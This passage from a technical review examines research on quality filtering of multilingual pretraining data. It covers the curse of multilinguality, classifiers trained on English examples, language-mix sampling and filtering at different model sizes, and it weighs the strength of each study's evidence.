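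They then used translation to vary language and quality independently. FineWeb-Edu was the good text and mC4 the poor text, each in English and in machine-translated French. After 200,000 steps, an English-French model trained only on good text scored within about 1 point of a single-language model trained only on good text. A single-language model trained on half good and half poor text also came within about 1 point. Models trained only on poor text did clearly worse.

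After 30,000 steps, the bilingual model was still 2 to 2.5 points behind in English. By then it had seen about 16 billion English tokens, half as many as the English model. Halving the text lowers scores more early in training, when a model is still improving quickly. There were also only about 54 billion tokens of good English text, so by the end of the long run the English model had gone through it nearly four times and the bilingual model about twice. The English model's extra passes probably helped it less than new text would have, and this would also have narrowed the gap.

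The experiment is good evidence that poor text can do more harm than sharing a long training run with a second language. It is weaker evidence about what causes the curse in ordinary corpora, for two reasons:

- The good French text was a translation of the good English text, so the bilingual model met the same facts in both languages. Ordinary French and English web pages overlap much less.
- Mixing both languages and qualities lowered English scores by about 2 points. But this figure averages two models, one with good English and poor French and the other with poor English and good French. The second would do worse in English even if French did no harm at all.

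### A filter trained only on English examples

Good text for most languages has to come from the web, so Seto and colleagues built the filter described earlier. Its good examples are all in English, and it combines an encoder that supports about 50 languages with logistic regression, a simple classifier.

They also trained French models on slices of the ranked corpus, each about a tenth of the total. The table gives average accuracy on the French Core tests after 200,000 steps.

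| French corpus | Unfiltered | Slice at 30th percentile | Slice at 60th percentile | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama2 | 48.4 | 46.9 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| FineWeb2 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 49.2 | 54.2 |

Scores rise with the percentile in both corpora, so a classifier trained only on English examples can rank French text usefully. The gain on FineWeb2 came even though the model went through the top 10%, about 34 billion tokens, about six times. In RedPajama2, keeping only the top 5% lowered the score to 49.3.

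FineWeb2 with only rule-based filtering beat the classifier's selection from RedPajama2 by 1.2 points. Better text extraction and rules can therefore help as much as a classifier, and developers should get them right first. In German, however, the two datasets scored nearly the same (49.8 and 49.9).

The choice of English examples affected the results. When Seto and colleagues trained the classifier to recognise pages graded 2 or higher in FineWeb-Edu, a model trained on the French text it selected did no better after 30,000 steps than one trained on unfiltered text. Reducing the grades to a yes-or-no label may have caused this, because Sabolčec and colleagues later got good results by predicting FineWeb-Edu's full range of scores.

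### What a second language adds

Seto and colleagues then trained bilingual models on data that was half English, from FineWeb-Edu, and half one other language, from FineWeb2. The table gives Core accuracy in the other language.

| Language | Alone, unfiltered | Alone, filtered | With English, unfiltered | With English, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 51.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 55.5 |
| German | 49.8 | 52.5 | 52.3 | 53.9 |
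| Chinese | 51.4 | 53.1 | 51.5 | 54.0 |

Every bilingual model did at least as well as its single-language counterpart, despite being trained on half as much text in the language tested. This is the opposite of the curse of multilinguality, but the translated tests favour this result because they include a lot of school science, which FineWeb-Edu covers well.

Training on a second language lowered the English score. A model trained only on FineWeb-Edu scored 62.2% on the English tests. Using unfiltered French FineWeb2 for half the training lowered this to 60.3%, and filtering the French text raised it to 61.1%. Filtering the German and Chinese text also raised the English score, by 1.6 and 0.6 points respectively. But filtering the French or German text in RedPajama2 made no difference to the English score. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is roughly 0.6 points,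 so these results are only limited evidence that cleaner text in one language helps preserve performance in another.

### Equal compute or equal text per language

Whether adding languages hurts a multilingual model (the "curse of multilinguality") depends partly on what is held fixed. If the total number of training tokens is fixed, each added language leaves less text for the others. If the number of tokens per language is fixed, the total grows, and any loss has to come from the languages sharing the model's limited capacity.

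Seto and colleagues trained a model on English, French, German and Chinese in equal parts and compared it with the bilingual models at two points in training. After 400,000 steps, when it had seen as much of each language as the bilingual models had, it scored 0.5 points lower in French, the same in German and 0.3 points higher in Chinese. At 200,000 steps, the same total training as the bilingual models, it was behind by 0.5 to 1.4 points. This gap probably overstates the loss, because the 200,000-step scores come from halfway through a longer run, before the learning rate had fallen.

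Messmer and colleagues trained one model with 1 billion parameters on 595 billion tokens, 119 billion in each of their five languages. They compared it with single-language models trained on 119 billion tokens each, so the amount of text per language was equal. They made this comparison with both filtered and unfiltered text. The table gives average ranks among the four models for each language (lower is better).

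| Language (benchmarks) | Filtered, five languages | Filtered, one language | Unfiltered, five languages | Unfiltered, one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (9) | 1.83 | 2.06 | 3.11 | 3.00 |
| German (8) | 1.50 | 2.13 | 3.44 | 2.94 |
| Arabic (16) | 1.97 | 2.00 | 3.28 | 2.75 |
| Danish (3) | 1.67 | 2.17 | 3.00 | 3.17 |
| Chinese (15) | 2.17 | 1.57 | 2.90 | 3.37 |

With filtered text, the five-language model ranked ahead of the single-language model in every language except Chinese. Without filtering, it ranked behind in French, German and Arabic. Messmer and colleagues conclude that filtering turns the "curse of multilinguality", in which training one model on several languages can lower its performance in each, into a benefit.

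The differences in average rank are too small to support such a firm conclusion. If all four models were equally good, the difference between two average ranks would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 places in Arabic and Chinese, 0.6 in French and German, and 1 in Danish. None of the differences between a five-language model and its single-language counterpart is much larger than this. The five rows also share the same two multilingual models, so one lucky run could skew all five.

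The five-language model was also trained on five times as many tokens as each model it was compared with. This comparison is reasonable for a developer who needs all five languages, because five separate models would take the same compute in total. It doesn't help a developer with a fixed budget of 119 billion tokens, who could give each language only 24 billion.

The individual scores show a clearer pattern than the ranks, with losses in school and exam knowledge and gains in most reading comprehension tests. Of the 13 knowledge results, 12 were lower in the filtered five-language model than in the filtered single-language models, and the average loss across all 13 was 1.2 points. The largest losses were in Chinese, where CMMLU fell from 33.1% to 30.6%. Without filtering, the average loss from combining languages was 1.3 points, so filtering made little difference. In reading comprehension,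 the filtered five-language model scored higher on 10 of 14 tests, including Belebele in all five languages.

One plausible explanation is that reading skills carry over between languages, while facts take up space in a small model. If so, filtering can raise a multilingual model's scores without removing the limit on how many facts it can store. A developer who cares most about knowledge in one language still has a reason to train a separate model for that language at this size.

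### Curating thirteen languages

*ÜberWeb* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, makes the strongest case that the curse of multilinguality comes from correctable faults in the data. The company trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. For each language pair, it compared training with neither half curated, only the English half curated, and both halves curated.

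Curating the English half of the data improved scores in the other language for 12 of the 13 pairs, all except the one with Bengali, with an average relative gain of 3.9%. Curating both halves raised the average gain to 16.9%. For a model that started at 35% accuracy, these relative gains would be about 1.4 and 5.9 percentage points. Curating the non-English half also improved English scores in 12 of the 13 pairs, but only by 1.2% on average.

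This result is consistent with Seto and colleagues' finding that good text in one language can help another, and shows that most of the benefit comes from improving a language's own text. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from filtering, because the company's process also includes selection by embedding and machine-written rephrasings. The company was also testing its own product. The "uncurated" text came from DCLM and FineWeb2, so it had already been through other filters.

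These three versions also don't measure the curse of multilinguality directly, because all of them are bilingual. Better text would probably help a single-language model too, so showing that curation removes the curse would require a smaller gap between bilingual and single-language models.

In the experiments, adding translations of random English pages to the uncurated text helped only slightly, while adding translations of high-scoring English pages gave a relative gain of 5.1%. It is therefore useful to filter pages for quality before translating them, although translated text has the weaknesses in native grammar and local knowledge described earlier.

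### How filtering changes the language mix

Filtering a multilingual corpus can change how much of each language remains. The table shows what would happen if a developer pooled the five corpora that Messmer and colleagues filtered with their best classifier. The filter was much looser in Arabic and Danish than in the other three languages.

| Language | Share of tokens before | Share of tokens after |
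|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 45% | 30% |
| German | 28% | 23% |
| French | 21% | 18% |
| Arabic | 4% | 15% |
| Danish | 3% | 14% |

The Danish share more than quadruples, so a model trained on the pooled text might improve in Danish even if the filter had chosen Danish pages at random. The model might get worse in Chinese because the Chinese share falls.

Even when the same percentage of documents is kept in every language, each language's share of the tokens depends on the classifier, because classifiers differ in the length of the documents they select. In a pool of Chinese, French and German, keeping 10% of the documents in each language leaves German with 33% of the tokens when the neural network selects them and 18% when fastText does (both trained on the larger example set).

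A single score threshold for all languages has a similar effect. In the experiments by Seto and colleagues, the top tenth of FineWeb2 began at a score of 0.292 in French, 0.275 in Chinese and 0.265 in German. Applying the French threshold to all three languages would therefore keep less than a tenth of the Chinese and German text.

Researchers avoid the problem by filtering each language separately and then sampling in fixed proportions. Messmer and colleagues gave each language the same number of tokens, while Sabolčec and colleagues preserved the proportions of the original corpus. A common compromise is temperature sampling, which gives a language with *n* tokens a share proportional to

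*n*^(1/τ).

With τ = 1, each language's share of the training data matches its share of the corpus, and higher values bring the shares closer together. For the five unfiltered corpora above, τ = 2 raises the Danish share from 3% to about 9%. In a run of 595 billion tokens, that is 52 billion tokens of Danish, or about half of the unfiltered Danish corpus. If the filter keeps only a tenth of the Danish text, the model has to train on the remaining text nearly five times. *ÜberWeb* warns that temperature sampling often leads to overfitting in languages with little text, and mentions UniMax, a method that limits the repetition.

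Developers should therefore choose the language mix before the retention rate. In its larger runs, DatologyAI gave about 8% of 1 trillion tokens to the 13 languages, an average of roughly 6 billion each. With that budget, even a strict filter causes little repetition in most of them. Hindi is one of the smallest, with about 25 billion tokens in FineWeb2 by the company's count, so training would pass over a 10% selection about two and a half times.

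### Average results at 3 and 8 billion parameters

Filtering studies rarely use models with more than about 2 billion parameters, but *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* compares the same filters in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

| Training text | 1 billion, from scratch | 3 billion, cooldown | 8 billion, cooldown |
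|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cooldown | – | 42.58 | 52.39 |
| No classifier | 38.52 | 44.00 | 52.85 |
| One classifier per language | 40.94 | 44.96 | 53.02 |
| Pooled classifier | 41.21 | 45.06 | 53.36 |
| FineWeb-Edu scores | 41.41 | 45.01 | 53.19 |
| DCLM-Baseline scores | 40.87 | 45.28 | 53.44 |

The best new classifiers, those based on English scores, raised benchmark results by 2.9 points at 1 billion parameters, 1.3 at 3 billion and 0.6 at 8 billion. The experiments differ in much more than model size, so these figures do not by themselves show that larger models benefit less from filtering.

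The most important difference is how much of the training text was filtered. The smallest model trained on filtered text throughout. For the larger two, the researchers started with partly trained models and used filtered text only in the cooldown, the last phase of training, when the learning rate falls. The cooldown covered 50 billion of the 3-billion-parameter model's 250 billion training tokens, or 20%, but less than 1% of the 8-billion-parameter model's.

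Before the cooldown, the 3-billion model had also trained on data prepared for Apertus, an open multilingual model whose developers include Sabolčec, Messmer and Jaggi. This data was 85% English FineWeb and 15% FineWeb2-HQ text from the top 33% of documents, so even the version with no classifier in the cooldown had trained on some filtered text. The cooldowns also used every language in FineWeb2, whereas the smallest model trained on English and 20 other languages.

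It is fairer to compare the gains from the cooldown itself. At 3 billion parameters, a cooldown on unfiltered text raised the average score by 1.4 points, and the best filtered cooldown raised it by 2.7. At 8 billion, the gains were 0.5 and 1.1 points. The best filter roughly doubled the gain at both sizes, so these results don't suggest that filtering matters less for the larger model. Each result comes from a single run and the differences at 8 billion are small, although all four filters did better than no classifier at both sizes.

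Seto and colleagues tested the effect of model size more directly, but over a narrower range. They trained English-French models at three sizes. At each size, they compared unfiltered RedPajama2 with its top 10% as the French half of the training data. Filtering raised the French average by 1.1 points at 350 million parameters and by 1.2 points at both 1.3 and 2.7 billion. In French-only models, the gain was about 2 points at the two smaller sizes and 1 point at the largest. The largest model trained on twice as many tokens and so repeated more of the filtered text, which may explain its smaller gain.

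DatologyAI's corpus was also used to train Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. Measuring how much curation helped at that scale would require a second version trained on uncurated text. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train the larger models from scratch, both with and without the filter. At 100 tokens per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 800 billion tokens, and each run takes about 64 times the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens.

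Filtering late in training may be enough for many purposes. Seto and colleagues switched 1.3-billion-parameter models to filtered text after 150,000 or 200,000 steps on unfiltered RedPajama2. Within another 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the models did about as well as one trained on filtered text from the start. A developer can therefore try a new filter on an existing model instead of training a new one, and a language with little good text may need only enough of it for the last part of training.
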